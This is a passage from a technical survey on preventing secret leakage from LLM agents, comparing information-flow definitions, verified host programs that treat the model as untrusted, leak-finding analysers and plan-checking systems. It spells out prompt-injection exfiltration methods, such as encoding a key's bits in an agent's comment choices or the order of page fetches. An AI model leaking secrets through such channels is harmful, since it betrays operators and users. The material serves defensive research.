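Explicit secrecy still limits what a program can leak. Schoepe and colleagues prove that a program that satisfies it reveals nothing beyond the outcomes of its branch decisions, so each two-way decision can reveal at most one bit. They also prove that a simple run-time monitor can enforce explicit secrecy by passing labels along with each assignment and stopping the program before it outputs anything with a secret label. Any run that the monitor never stops satisfies explicit secrecy.

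Anyone applying the definition must first divide the system into data and control. Schoepe and colleagues note that if everything counts as control, every program passes, and if everything counts as data, the result is a form of noninterference. Their rule of thumb is to treat whatever directly contains secrets as data. This is easy to follow in a small program with variables and if statements, but an agent's context contains the key and also determines the next action, so it is both data and control.

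Costa and colleagues, who adapted the definition to agents, put the conversation on the control side and the files and databases that the tools use on the data side. Their version counts each tool call, with its original arguments, as a step of the run. Read literally, it therefore allows the model to copy the whole key from its context into a comment, because the repeated call posts the same text whatever the key is. The label tracking in their paper would stop that comment, because it gives the model's output the labels of everything in the context. If the context counted as data rather than control, the model would be one step in a computation, and even its choice between "looks fine" and "looks wrong" would be an explicit flow.

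So the bound of one bit per decision does not carry over to a model. An if statement has two outcomes, but a model writing a free-text comment chooses among all possible comments, and one comment can contain the entire key. The bound applies only if something outside the model restricts the model to a short list of actions.

### How many runs would reveal a key

Suppose the host program restricts the agent to posting only "looks fine" or "looks wrong". An attacker who wants a 128-bit key can ask about the first bit in the first run, the second bit in the second, and so on. After 128 runs the attacker has the key, even though each run satisfies explicit secrecy.

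A longer list of comments makes this faster. A choice among n comments carries up to log₂ n bits, so the attacker needs 128 / log₂ n runs, rounded up.

| Comments to choose from | Bits per run | Runs for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 |

Sixteen comments would suit a key written in hexadecimal, because each of its 32 characters has 16 possible values. The attacker can ask for one character at a time, and if the model sometimes gets one wrong, the attacker only has to repeat the question.

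One run may be enough to leak the whole key. Suppose the attacker owns a website with two pages, and the injected text tells the agent to go through the key in order, fetching the first page for every 0 and the second for every 1. Both addresses are fixed text that contains no part of the key, but after 128 fetches the attacker can read a 128-bit key from the order of the requests in the website's log.

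The first leaked bits of a 128-bit key help the attacker little. After 64 bits, about 18 billion billion keys remain possible. After 100, about 268 million remain, which is few enough to search if the attacker can test guesses quickly. The operator can make the attacker start over by replacing the key, since bits of the old key don't help in guessing a new random one.

Other secrets are smaller than a key. Whether a customer has a certain disease is a single bit, so the first run reveals the whole secret.

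### Whether noninterference is too strict for agents

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer of an agent's tool calls may learn something from its decisions. They accept this because they think noninterference would be too restrictive. They argue that, in practice, once an agent had called a tool that may read secret data, it could no longer call any tool that may change something public.

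This would have stopped the harmless run in the deployment example. Reordering the calls would not help, because the agent learned from deploy which error to look up, and deploy needed the key. Denning describes two systems from the 1970s that worked this way, letting a process write to an object only if everything the process was cleared to read could flow there. This rule blocks both implicit and explicit flows without analyzing the program.

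The strictness comes more from the limits of what people can prove about a model than from noninterference itself. The agent's comment about the outdated runtime satisfies noninterference if the agent would have posted the same words whatever the key was. But nobody can prove that it would have, so an enforcement system has to reject the comment.

Explicit secrecy has also worked well in ordinary software. Costa and colleagues cite web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in Android apps. Schoepe and colleagues think taint tracking has succeeded largely because it ignores branches, which are hard to track in large languages. But they warn that ignoring branches makes taint tracking unsound, especially against malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit.

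An agent that reads untrusted pages is closer to malicious code than to careless code, because whoever writes the injected text chooses the condition, the two comments and the number of repetitions. Anyone with a GitHub account could start Cline's agent, and 128 bug reports is not many. Costa and colleagues' argument is persuasive for an agent that leaks secrets by mistake, or one that an attacker can reach only a few times before the key changes, but it is much weaker for an agent that strangers can start whenever they like.

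### Releasing information on purpose

Even an agent that no attacker can reach must usually reveal something about its secrets. When the deployment agent calls deploy, the hosting company's server rejects the call if the key is wrong. If the agent then reports that the deployment failed because of an old runtime version, readers can infer that the server accepted the key. Strict noninterference would forbid this report, even though the user started the agent to get it.

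The usual solution is declassification, a deliberate release of chosen information to a chosen recipient. Schoepe and colleagues illustrate it with a web server that logs the requests it receives, some of which contain passwords. If the server logs a whole request, it violates explicit secrecy. The programmer can instead write a function that removes the password and declare its result releasable:

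```
declassify(remove_password(request))
output_to_log(remove_password(request))
```

To allow this, they mark certain outputs as release events. If f describes the steps so far and g the next step, the program must satisfy

K(s, g ∘ f) = K(s, f) unless g is a release event

where g ∘ f means f followed by g. What an observer knows may grow at a release and must stay the same at every other output. The log entry passes because it repeats what the program has just released.

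The guarantee now depends on remove_password. If a user types a password into the wrong field and the function misses it, the program still passes and the password ends up in the log. The deployment agent's guarantee would likewise depend on how the released text is produced. The host program could read the runtime version from its own field in the configuration and release only that, and a person could check the few lines of code involved. But releasing a comment that the model wrote with the key in its context would require trusting the model to have left the key out.

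It also matters who can cause a release. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that lets an agent send secret data out only if everything that influenced the call came from trusted sources. They treat such a release as intentional and relate the policy to robust declassification, which aims to keep attackers from influencing what a program releases. Under this policy, the agent could not release secret data after reading the wiki page. But a model can leak a secret by mistake even when all its data comes from trusted sources. If it pasted the whole configuration into a comment during such a run, the call would comply with the policy even though nobody intended the release.

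The host program can also limit the size of a release. Costa and colleagues have a separate model read the secret text and answer in a fixed format, such as yes/no or one item from a list, and they let policies depend on how much information the format can carry. This limits each answer but not the total, so 128 yes-or-no answers can still reveal a 128-bit key. To limit the total, the host program would have to count the bits released about each key across all runs and replace the key before the count got too high.

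## The view that the model should be treated as unknown code

When a compiler's escape analysis reaches a call to a function whose code is unavailable, it assumes that anything passed to the function may escape, and continues. An analysis of an agent can treat the model similarly, by assuming it might output anything. If the host program keeps a secret from a forbidden tool under that assumption, the guarantee holds even when the model is confused or controlled by an attacker, and proving it doesn't require understanding the model.

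Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, argue that such a guarantee would still hold if the model were replaced. Training a model to behave well, or monitoring its written reasoning, works only if the model has properties that nobody can prove. They cite experiments in which hidden bad behaviour persisted through safety training, and they expect assumptions about models to become harder to check as models become more capable. The host program is ordinary code, and a proof about it that covers every possible model output also covers the outputs of a better model. They compare this to a nuclear reactor in which gravity drops the control rods if the active controls fail. The authorisation language in *Agenra* (2026) is also meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

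Some researchers doubt that static analysis suits agents, because it normally assumes that source code determines what a program does. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper on a common standard for connecting models to tools, points out that nobody can determine an agent's exact sequence of tool calls beforehand. That is true, but a worst-case analysis doesn't have to predict the sequence because it allows for every possible one.

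### Every tool is within reach of the key

In an agent, the call that an analyser cannot examine is model(context). Whaley and Rinard's rule for such calls needs one change here, because a secret can come back in a different form:

If the context may contain a secret k, the next output may name any tool, and the tool's arguments may contain k or anything computed from k.

The basic host program runs whatever call the model outputs, so once it has appended the result of read_config to the context, the analysis must assume that the key can reach fetch_page, post_comment, ask_helper and the final answer, as well as deploy. Until then the key is safe, unless someone has put it in the developer's instructions or the user's request. A model has almost no chance of guessing a random 128-bit key, so a key that has never been in the context is protected in much the same way as a Java reference that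 the unknown code never received.

More precise analysis does not change this result. A flow-sensitive analysis separates the calls before read_config from those after it, but in the basic loop the model determines the order, so a call to post_comment can always come after read_config. Path-sensitivity does not help either, because the model chooses which tool to call internally. Ten calls to five tools can form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, but distinguishing them adds nothing, because the analysis only has to track whether read_config has run before each call.

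Checking the tools one at a time does not help either. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes one tool that queries a database and another that updates GitHub projects. Both pass a check for tools that can access sensitive data and also communicate with the outside, because neither does both. An agent that uses the first and then the second can still send private records to GitHub, and the paper's system catches this only during the run.

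Path-sensitivity is useful when the host program itself restricts the order or choice of tools, because an analyser can read that restriction in the code.

### Withdrawing tools after the key arrives

Suppose the developer changes the deployment agent so that it loses its public tools as soon as it reads the configuration. The program below treats the final answer as a sixth tool that ends the run.

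```
open = {read_config, fetch_page, deploy,
        post_comment, ask_helper, answer}
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output.tool not in open:
        stop, and show the user a fixed notice
    result = run(output.tool, output.arguments)
    if output.tool = read_config:
        open = {read_config, deploy}
    context = context + result
```

For the purposes of the analysis, this program has only two states.

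| State | Calls the host program runs | Calls it refuses | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key not yet read | All six | None | "Key read" after read_config; otherwise unchanged |
| Key read | read_config, deploy | fetch_page, post_comment, ask_helper, answer | Unchanged |

The proof needs one invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run: whenever the context may contain the key, open contains only read_config and deploy. This holds at the start because the context does not yet contain the key. If no other tool returns the key, it can enter only through the result of read_config. The program narrows open before appending that result and never widens open again. So the key never reaches the other three tools or the final answer, for any model, any web page and any number of turns. A poisoned wiki page could still cause the model to read the configuration and then try to post it,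 but the host program would block the second call.

This also stops most implicit flows. The model makes all its public calls before it has the key, so changing the key cannot change the comments on the issue page. That is noninterference, a stronger property than explicit secrecy. But if a deployment changes a public website, the model could still leak one bit of the key by choosing whether to deploy. Anyone who can see when the run ends may also learn something about the key from how long the run took.

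The certificate also depends on the code of the `deploy` tool, which must send the key only to the hosting company, even if the model supplies a different address or puts the key in the build.

If several loops share a context, each loop must narrow `open` before it appends the result. Otherwise, a second loop could pass the key to the model and run a call to `post_comment` before the first loop had narrowed `open`. The formal results in *Agenra* avoid such cases by assuming that the agent makes one call at a time.

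The restriction makes the agent much less useful. The agent can read the key and reproduce the failed deployment, but it cannot then look up the error code, comment on the issue page or explain the failure to the user.

### A precedent in JavaScript

Security researchers faced a similar problem when websites began to run other people's code. A page that shows an advertisement may have to run the advertiser's JavaScript, which could steal data or alter the page. One solution is to let that code use only a small programming interface (API) of functions that the page's owner wrote. The owner then wants to know that no combination of calls to those functions will give the code access to a critical object.

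In 2011, Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*, showed how to prove this without seeing the untrusted code. Their introductory example is a log that outsiders may add to but not read. In slightly altered form:

```
var log = privateLog;
var api = {
    push:  function(x)    { log.push(x); },
    store: function(i, x) { log[i] = x; }
};
```

An attacker can get access to the log by using the two functions together, even though neither returns the log and each looks safe alone. The attacker first calls store with the word "push" in place of a number and their own function as the second argument. This replaces the log's built-in push operation, so the next call to api.push runs the attacker's function on the log itself.

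The property to prove concerns a trusted program t, a set P of forbidden objects and a test variable un, in which the untrusted code tries to store one of them. Let S₀(t) be the set of starting states that combine t with any untrusted program at all. Then t confines P if

PtsTo(un, Reach(S₀(t))) ∩ P = ∅

where Reach gives every state that the program can get into, and PtsTo gives every object that un may refer to in those states.

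Taly and colleagues compute a set at least as large as this one. Their analysis ignores the order of statements and keeps one record for each function, no matter how many places call it. Their tool turns the trusted code into a list of facts and applies rules to them until no new facts appear. One rule is that if y may refer to an object and the program assigns y to x, x may refer to that object too.

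For the untrusted code, the tool adds facts for every assignment, every read or write of a field, and every call with every argument that such code could perform on the objects it can reach. These facts are the same whatever the attacker writes, so one calculation covers all attackers. The analysis ignores order, so it can represent the infinitely many sequences of calls with a finite set of facts. The paper includes a proof that if the tool finds no forbidden object in un, no untrusted program can put one there.

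Taly and colleagues tried the tool on ADsafe, a library of about 1,700 lines that Yahoo! used to contain advertisements. Other researchers had examined ADsafe for years, partly with automated tools. The analysis took under five and a half minutes and reported that two of the library's functions could leak the document object, which gives control of the whole page. ADsafe kept such objects in fields with reserved names that untrusted code could not use directly, but one of its functions would write to any field the caller named. Taly's team exploited this in a working attack, and Yahoo! adopted their repair. The tool then proved that the repaired library kept the document object confined.

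The proof assumes a restricted version of JavaScript in which, for example, untrusted code cannot alter built-in objects. No browser ran this version at the time, so Taly and colleagues wrote a script to imitate it, but they had not proved the script correct. They also added notes to the ADsafe code to specify for the tool which field names could occur at certain points. The tool gave many false alarms on another library, from Google's Caja project. Almost every function in that library passed its result through the same helper, and the tool kept only one record for the helper, so it mixed up all the results.

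For agents, this is good evidence that worst-case analysis of an interface can work on real code and find mistakes that experts missed. But the analysis tool tracks references, so it would not flag a function that returned a copy of the private log's contents. The JavaScript attacker also starts without the critical object, whereas the deployment agent's model needs the key to call deploy. The method is better suited to checking whether a model could obtain the key through its tools than to checking what it could do with the key afterwards.

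### A proof for every action the model could take

Moon and Varshney bring the idea to agents. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the model as a procedure without a body:

```
GetAction(state) returns (action: Action)
```

The checker can't examine the model's code, so it must allow for every value of the type Action, which lists the things the host program can do for the model. This is called havoc. The proof concerns what the host program does with the action it receives.

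They describe the host program as a machine with states S, actions A and events E. An event is something that happens at the boundary with the outside world, such as reading a file. In each step, the machine starts in state s, receives action a from the model, produces event e and moves to state s′. A refused action produces an event with no outside effect. The safety policy is a condition on a single step, written Π(s, a, e, s′).

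Proving such a condition directly about a large program is difficult, so they use two machines. M is a simple model of how the host program should behave, and I describes how it does behave. I refines M if there is a way to match their states and events that meets three conditions:

- The starting states of M and I match.
- Whenever M and I are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
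- If the step of M satisfies its policy, the matching step of I satisfies the policy for I.

The theorem is that if M obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and I refines M, then every step of I obeys its policy, whatever model supplies the actions. This holds because the first two conditions give, for any run of I, a run of M with the same actions. M obeys its policy throughout that run, since it does so for every sequence of actions, and the third condition then implies that I obeys its policy too.

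To apply the result to a running agent, they also assume effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through actions in the list and that each effect corresponds to an event in the proof. The theorem doesn't cover an effect that bypasses the list, for instance through a fault in Python or the operating system. They recommend a sandbox, a restricted environment for running the program, as a second layer for such cases. Users also have to trust Dafny, the written policy and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into an action.

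Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, with four types of action. They proved three things about it:

- It reads files only inside a chosen folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a set number of steps.

Another set of language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny checked them in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program. Dafny then translated the checked program into Python, and the Python version blocked every forbidden action in the tests.

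They also found that a proof can succeed without protecting anything. In some runs, the template for the safety policy had no field for the agent's sensitive action. The model writing the description left the nearest field empty, so the policy was true only because it had nothing to restrict. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three extra checks meant to catch worthless specifications. A person still has to confirm that the policy covers the right events.

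None of the three PocketFlow results would protect the deployment agent's key. If post_comment is on the approved list, a comment containing the whole key complies with the policy. But the framework can express the rule from the previous example. Let key_read be a variable in the host program that becomes true when read_config runs. The policy is then:

Π(s, a, e, s′): if e sends data to fetch_page, post_comment, ask_helper or the user, then s.key_read is false.

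The two-state table can serve as M, and the loop with the shrinking list of tools as I.

A policy cannot depend on what text means. Moon and Varshney give truthfulness and the absence of deception or manipulation as examples of properties outside its scope. A policy can therefore reject an exact copy of the key but not every disguised form of it. It also cannot express noninterference, because Π applies to one step of one run. The policy above avoids this problem by forbidding all public calls once the key has arrived. The proof does not cover timing or other side channels.

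### Analysers that look for likely leaks

Several groups have built tools that examine agents before or during testing and report probable leaks. Most of these tools do not try to prove that an agent has no leaks. Precision and recall are useful for comparing them. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real leaks that it reports. A sound analysis would have 100% recall for the leaks it covers.

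*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proof. Some agents follow a workflow graph, in which a developer fixes the steps and the permitted moves between them. Agentproof extracts this graph from programs written in any of four common frameworks and searches it for routes that break a rule, treating every conditional move as possible. For example, to check that a person approves each use of a sensitive tool, it deletes all the approval steps and looks for a remaining route to that tool. A compiler runs the same kind of reachability test on a connection graph.

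Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows, and Agentproof found all the structural faults they had planted, with no false alarms. Its check for human approval had a precision of 75%, excluding the reports they considered arguable, which by subtraction were six out of ten. They prove that the structural checks are sound for the graph, but the proof applies to the agent only if Agentproof extracted the graph correctly. In one framework, Agentproof recognised approval steps by looking for "human" in their names.

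Agentproof also has a small language for rules about the order of events, but none of its seven forms directly expresses "after this, never that", the rule the deployment agent needs. And for an agent whose model chooses freely among its tools, the graph would connect every node to every other, so the analysis would again show that every tool is reachable.

Invariant Labs accepts that result and uses it to find risky combinations of tools. Its toxic flow analysis builds a graph of possible tool sequences and labels each tool by how trustworthy and sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. The analysis then scores the sequences that could cause harm, particularly those that combine untrusted instructions, private data and a way to send data out, all of which the deployment agent has. Invariant Labs published no test set or accuracy figures with the method and did not claim soundness.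 In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks still called it a primary technique for examining agents.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for agents that send more data than the user asked for when no attacker is involved. In its example, a user asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent includes the credit card number. AgentRaft first compares the types of each tool's inputs and outputs to find which tools could pass data to which others. A language model removes the links that make no sense, and another writes requests that should make an agent call the tools in each remaining chain. AgentRaft then runs the agent and tracks the data, while three models vote on whether each item was necessary.

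Lin and colleagues tested their system on four agents they had built with tools based on ones from a public directory. Of 608 chains of tools, 347 (57%) sent out too much data. They call the graph an over-approximation of the sensible tool combinations, but it missed 20 real links (93.77% recall, 96.47% precision), so a proof based on it would be unsound. The voting models did better, with 98.25% recall and 97.48% precision. Those figures come from a sample of requests that had already caused a leak, so they do not show how many leaking requests the system missed. Lin and colleagues think that modelling an agent's data flows from its code alone would probably fail, and they present their system as a form of testing.

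In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) examine the code and settings around the model. Their tool follows untrusted data from a function's inputs to dangerous operations, such as running a command. It also searches for exposed keys by their typical format and checks configuration files for excessive permissions. On 22 samples with 42 known flaws, it found 40 (95.24% recall) and raised six false alarms (86.96% precision). Two general-purpose tools found fewer than a third of the flaws.

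Those figures are for the flaws Agent Audit was built to find. It follows data only within a single function, so it could report an API key left in a settings file, but not the route from read_config through the model to post_comment. It also gives each finding a confidence score and hides findings that score below 0.30. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment. Hiding low-confidence findings makes sense for a tool that developers run every day, but a sound analysis would have to report them.

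*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which builds a separate graph for each sensitive operation in a program. The graph records which inputs may influence the operation and which safeguards may restrict it. For example, two agents may both run system commands, but one may first overwrite the model's input with a fixed command. In 67 public code repositories, the tool found 23,866 sensitive operations and evidence of an influencing input for 41.15% of them. For calls to external tools, the figure was 11.28%. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours by hand; one was a confirmed vulnerability and another awaited disclosure. Cui reports neither precision nor recall for finding vulnerabilities, and states that the graphs do not prove that an input can reach an operation.

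In *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026) treat the model as untrusted, as Moon and Varshney do, and go on to repair the leaks they find. Their system parses an agent's code, uses a language model to list and rank possible leaks, and rewrites prompts, tool permissions and outgoing requests to block the worst. It then attacks the repaired agent and repeats the process up to ten times. On four of five test applications, no later attack succeeded. On the fifth, a network monitor, 7.4% of attacks that used urgency or pressure still worked.

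On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the repaired agents resisted 74.1% of attacks, compared with 66.7% for the benchmark's own defence. Shukla and colleagues do not report how many of the possible leaks their analysis listed, so the analysis can be judged only by how well the repairs worked.

| Analyser | Test set | Precision | Recall | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentproof | 18 workflows by its developers | 100% for structural faults; 75% for human approval | All planted structural faults | For the extracted graph only |
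| Toxic flow analysis | None published | Not reported | Not reported | Not claimed |
| AgentRaft | Four agents by its developers, with 608 tool chains | 96.47% for links; 97.48% for exposed data | 93.77% for links; 98.25% for exposed data | Not claimed |
| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 flaws | 86.96% | 95.24% | Not claimed |
| AgentSecGraph | 67 repositories | Not reported | Not reported | Expressly denied |
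| Preemptive hardening | Five applications and AgentDojo | Not reported | Not reported | Not claimed |

These tools can help a developer decide where to look, and some find real faults quickly. But an attacker needs only one leak that they miss. A recall of 95% on known flaws does not bound the chance of such a leak, because attackers can search for the cases the test set left out.

### Whether any useful agent would pass

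The main objection to treating the model as unknown code is that this is too restrictive for useful agents, since even the harmless deployment run fails the test. Costa and colleagues raise the same objection to noninterference.

Shukla and colleagues provide some figures. They compared their repaired applications with a modified version of the system of Costa and colleagues, which enforces its rules during the run but also assumes that the model's output may contain anything in its context. On ordinary tasks with no attack, the applications behaved as follows:

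| Application | Tasks completed with strict flow control | Tasks completed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 100% |
| Hiring assistant | 0% | 97.1% |
| HR assistant | 38.5% | 76.9% |
| Trip planner | 80% | 100% |
| Network monitor | 90% | 100% |

The developers of the competing method made this comparison by adapting the stricter system to their own applications. A team that designed an application around flow control from the start might lose much less. Still, the two zeros show what can happen when someone adds a strict rule to an agent designed without it.

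Moon and Varshney reply that the strength of the guarantee depends on the interface the developer chooses. If the list of actions is short and specific, the proof can rule out a great deal. If one of the actions is "run any command", the proof shows only that the agent may run any command. Cline's bug-sorting agent had such an action, and a proof about its list of tools would not have stopped an attacker from filling the shared cache. On this view, a developer whose agent fails the test should redesign the interface before giving up on the proof.

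Suppose the deployment agent's hosting company publishes a list of its 32 error codes. After deploy fails, the host program checks that the reply contains a code from the list, discards the whole context and starts a new one with only the user's request and the code. It then restores the public tools and removes read_config and deploy for the rest of the run. The model can now look up the error, comment on the issue page and answer the user in its own words, because the key is no longer in its context.

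Only the error code passes from the first context to the second. An attacker who controls the model could try to cause a particular error to send a message, but one of 32 codes carries at most five bits. The attacker would need at least 26 runs to obtain a 128-bit key this way, and the operator could replace the key before then. As before, the certificate does not cover timing or anything outsiders can learn from the deployments themselves.

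This agent does nearly all of the original job, and its guarantee holds for any model. But the developer had to know in advance that the error code was the only fact worth keeping. If the cause of the failure had been in a long free-text log, no short list of codes would have been enough. The objection is therefore much weaker for an agent with one well-understood job than for a general assistant, whose developer cannot know which tools a request will need, or in what order, until the user makes it.

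## The view that the model should write a program that is checked before it runs

In the basic agent loop, an analyser has no code to read at the point where the model chooses its next call. The host program could instead ask the model for a whole program containing every call, and check that program before running any of it. The model is still unknown code, but an analyser can read the program it writes, follow the key from one variable to the next, and find the conditions under which each call runs. Nobody has to predict what the model will write or trust it, because the check happens after the program is written and rejects any program that leaks the key, whether the leak is accidental or deliberate.

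Meijer compares this to Java, which checks that code from unknown authors uses memory and types correctly before running it. Writing a program that passes may be difficult, but checking it is quick and doesn't require trusting its author.

Writing the program before any tool runs also protects against prompt injection. A web page fetched later is only the value of a variable, so it cannot add a call to the finished program. An attacker can still reach the model through a tool's description, which the model reads while planning. In one of Meijer's examples, the description of an email tool includes an instruction to send a summary of all mail to an outside address. The model may add this call to the program, but a checker can find it there.

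### The deployment task as a plan

Here is a plan for the deployment agent, with one branch:

```
1  config = read_config()
2  code   = deploy(config.key)
3  if code = "ok":
4      answer("The deployment works now.")
   else:
5      page   = fetch_page(docs + code)
6      advice = summarise(page)
7      post_comment("Error " + code + " on runtime " + config.version)
8      answer(advice)
```

The variable `docs` holds the fixed address of the documentation, and `summarise` passes the page to a separate model with no tools. The developer has marked the `key` field as secret and the other fields as public, and has declassified the result of `deploy`, which is either "ok" or one of the hosting company's 32 error codes.

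| Path | What each sink receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | deploy: the key; answer: fixed text | Accepted |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | deploy: the key; fetch_page: the code; post_comment: the code and the version; answer: a summary of a public page | Accepted |

Both paths satisfy the rule, so the plan is safe for any key, any reply from the hosting company and any web page. If someone has poisoned the wiki, the summary may contain bad advice, but no line of the plan posts the configuration. The plan does the same work as the harmless run, which the worst-case analysis of the loop had to reject.

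Now change only line 7:

```
7      post_comment("Deployment failed with " + text(config))
```

The full configuration text includes the key, so it is secret. The first path is still clean, but the second sends a secret to a public page, so the checker rejects the whole plan before line 1 runs. A tester who ran the plan when the deployment succeeded would have found nothing wrong.

Denning and Denning's rule for if statements would also reject a plan whose third line tested the first character of the key.

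### Checkers that follow labels through a plan

In *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), the model plans from the user's request alone, without seeing which tools are installed. It invents the tools the plan needs, such as a document loader, and a second model later matches each one to a real tool. A malicious tool description therefore cannot influence the order of the calls. The plan is a program in a small subset of Python with if statements and restricted loops.

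Every tool f has a clearance, and every variable has a label. With ⊔ for combining labels and ⊑ for "may flow to", a call f(x₁, …, xₙ) passes if

label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ) ⊑ clearance(f)

and its result then gets the label clearance(f). In one example, a plan loads the user's bank details and emails them with a tool that has clearance only for personal data, so the checker rejects it. Another plan has a loop that first sends the variable a over the network and then loads the bank details into a. The first pass sends an empty string and the second sends the bank details. To catch this, the checker goes through the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing, much as a compiler analyses a method that calls itself.

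Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use an even smaller language. A plan is a list in JSON, a common data format, with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question a separate model that has no tools, show something to the user, branch, and loop. Each value v has a confidentiality label C(v) and an integrity label I(v), which records how far it is trusted. It may flow to a destination d if

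C(v) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(v).

A computed value takes the secrecy label of its most secret input and the trust label of its least trusted input, and steps inside a branch inherit the labels of the branch's condition. The model gets one attempt, and if the plan fails, the request ends. The host program does not return the reason to the model, so an attacker cannot use the checker's replies to refine a bad plan.

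When a step would show the user something forbidden, SPA shows a marker instead and continues. This hides the text, but if the marker appears in only one branch of a condition that depends on a secret, it still reveals which branch ran.

Meijer's proposal also uses a JSON plan, in which each step names a function, its arguments, a variable for the result and the next step. An existing analyser such as CodeQL can search the plan for a path from a forbidden source to a sink. Proof tools such as Dafny could check rules about a plan's effects. For example, a user asks the model to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a plan that deletes every text file because that plan is shorter. The plan would satisfy a rule that only requires those two files to be gone, so the rule must also require that every other file stays. Meijer reports no experiments.

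DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* describes a working checker of about 200 lines for agent programs written in a language based on Prolog. The checker looks for untrusted data that reaches dangerous operations, but it examines each clause (roughly, each function) separately, so it misses any flow from one clause to another. A compiler would catch such flows with method summaries.

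Li and colleagues tested ACE on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains instructions to call an attacker's tool. With the best pair of models, ACE completed 75.2% of the tasks, and most failures came from the step that matches imagined tools with real ones. No attacker's tool ever ran, which follows from the design, since no tool output reaches a model. This result is evidence for planning before reading, but it does not test the flow rule, which Li and colleagues support only with worked examples. The rule also depends on the user to label every source, and it cannot detect a leak from a source the user forgot to label.

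Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo with and without its flow checks, which separates the two effects:

| | Without flow checks | With flow checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Successful attacks out of 949 | 4 | 0 |

Planning before reading had already stopped almost every attack. The flow checks stopped the last four, but they also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Most of that loss came from the integrity rule, which rejects a plan that passes text from an outside source to a more trusted action, even though many ordinary tasks require this. Someone who only wanted to keep a key secret could relax that rule, so the drop to 29% is weak evidence of how many tasks would be lost by enforcing secrecy alone.

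Because they track secrecy, however, both systems would reject the deployment plan that passed above. Since deploy receives the key, both treat its result and the condition on line 3 as secret. Neither system would then allow a call to fetch_page or post_comment in either branch, and neither language has a way to declassify values. SPA also labels the configuration as a whole, so even the runtime version would count as secret. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields as future work.

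### Capture checking

Capture checking tracks the references through which data could leave, whereas labels track the data itself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies capture checking in TACIT, a system in which the agent acts by writing programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language.

In TACIT, a program needs a capability for every effect it has on the outside world. Suppose the object issues is a capability for posting on the issue page. Code without a reference to issues cannot post there. The compiler also records, in the type of each value, which capabilities that value can reach. Take a function that posts whatever text it receives:

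```
(s: String) => issues.post(s)       // type: String ->{issues} Unit
```

The type means that the function takes a string, returns no useful value, and may use `issues`. The capture set, in braces, lists every capability the function might use. A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> String`. It can compute a result from its input but has no effect on anything else. The compiler accepts a function with a smaller capture set where a larger one is allowed, but not the reverse.

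Types can also keep a capability inside a block. TACIT gives access to files through a function with this signature, slightly simplified:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

It creates a capability for the folder root, passes it to the block, and withdraws it when the block ends. The mark ^ tells the compiler to track the capability. A program might try to keep it for later:

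```
val later = requestFileSystem("/project"): fs =>
    () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file after the block had ended. That function has the type ->{fs} String, which mentions fs. But T, the type of the block's result, must make sense outside the block, where the name fs does not exist. No choice of T fits, so the compiler rejects the program. Hiding the capability in a list or an outside variable fails for the same reason. A handle for a single file cannot escape the block either, because its type mentions the file system it came from.

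Among the methods people have applied to agents, capture checking is therefore the most similar to escape analysis. Escape analysis proves that no reference to an object outlives a method, and capture checking proves that no reference to a capability outlives a block. Both over-approximate what each value can reach and use a summary in place of a function's code. In capture checking the summary is the function's type, so the compiler can check each function separately. The main difference is that, in doubtful cases, escape analysis leaves the object on the heap and the program still runs, whereas capture checking rejects the program and the model has to write another.

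### A wrapper for secrets

On its own, capture checking has the same gap as escape analysis, because it tracks references and a key is a string. TACIT closes the gap with a wrapper called Classified. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it gets the content inside this wrapper, and the agent's code can work on the content only through operations such as map:

```
trait Classified[T]:
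    def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]

val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("deploy.key")

key.map(k => k.reverse)                  // accepted
key.map(k => { issues.post(k); k })      // rejected
```

The plain arrow in the type of `f` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. The second function has the type `String ->{issues} String`, so the compiler rejects it.

The accepted function has the whole key and may reverse it, halve it or encrypt it. The compiler doesn't track these changes, but the function holds no reference through which a disguised key could leave, and map puts the result back in a wrapper. The earlier Java method that stored the key plus 1 in a static variable would fail here, because writing to an outside variable is an effect. The wrapper thus reduces the problem from tracking information, which escape analysis can't do, to checking references.

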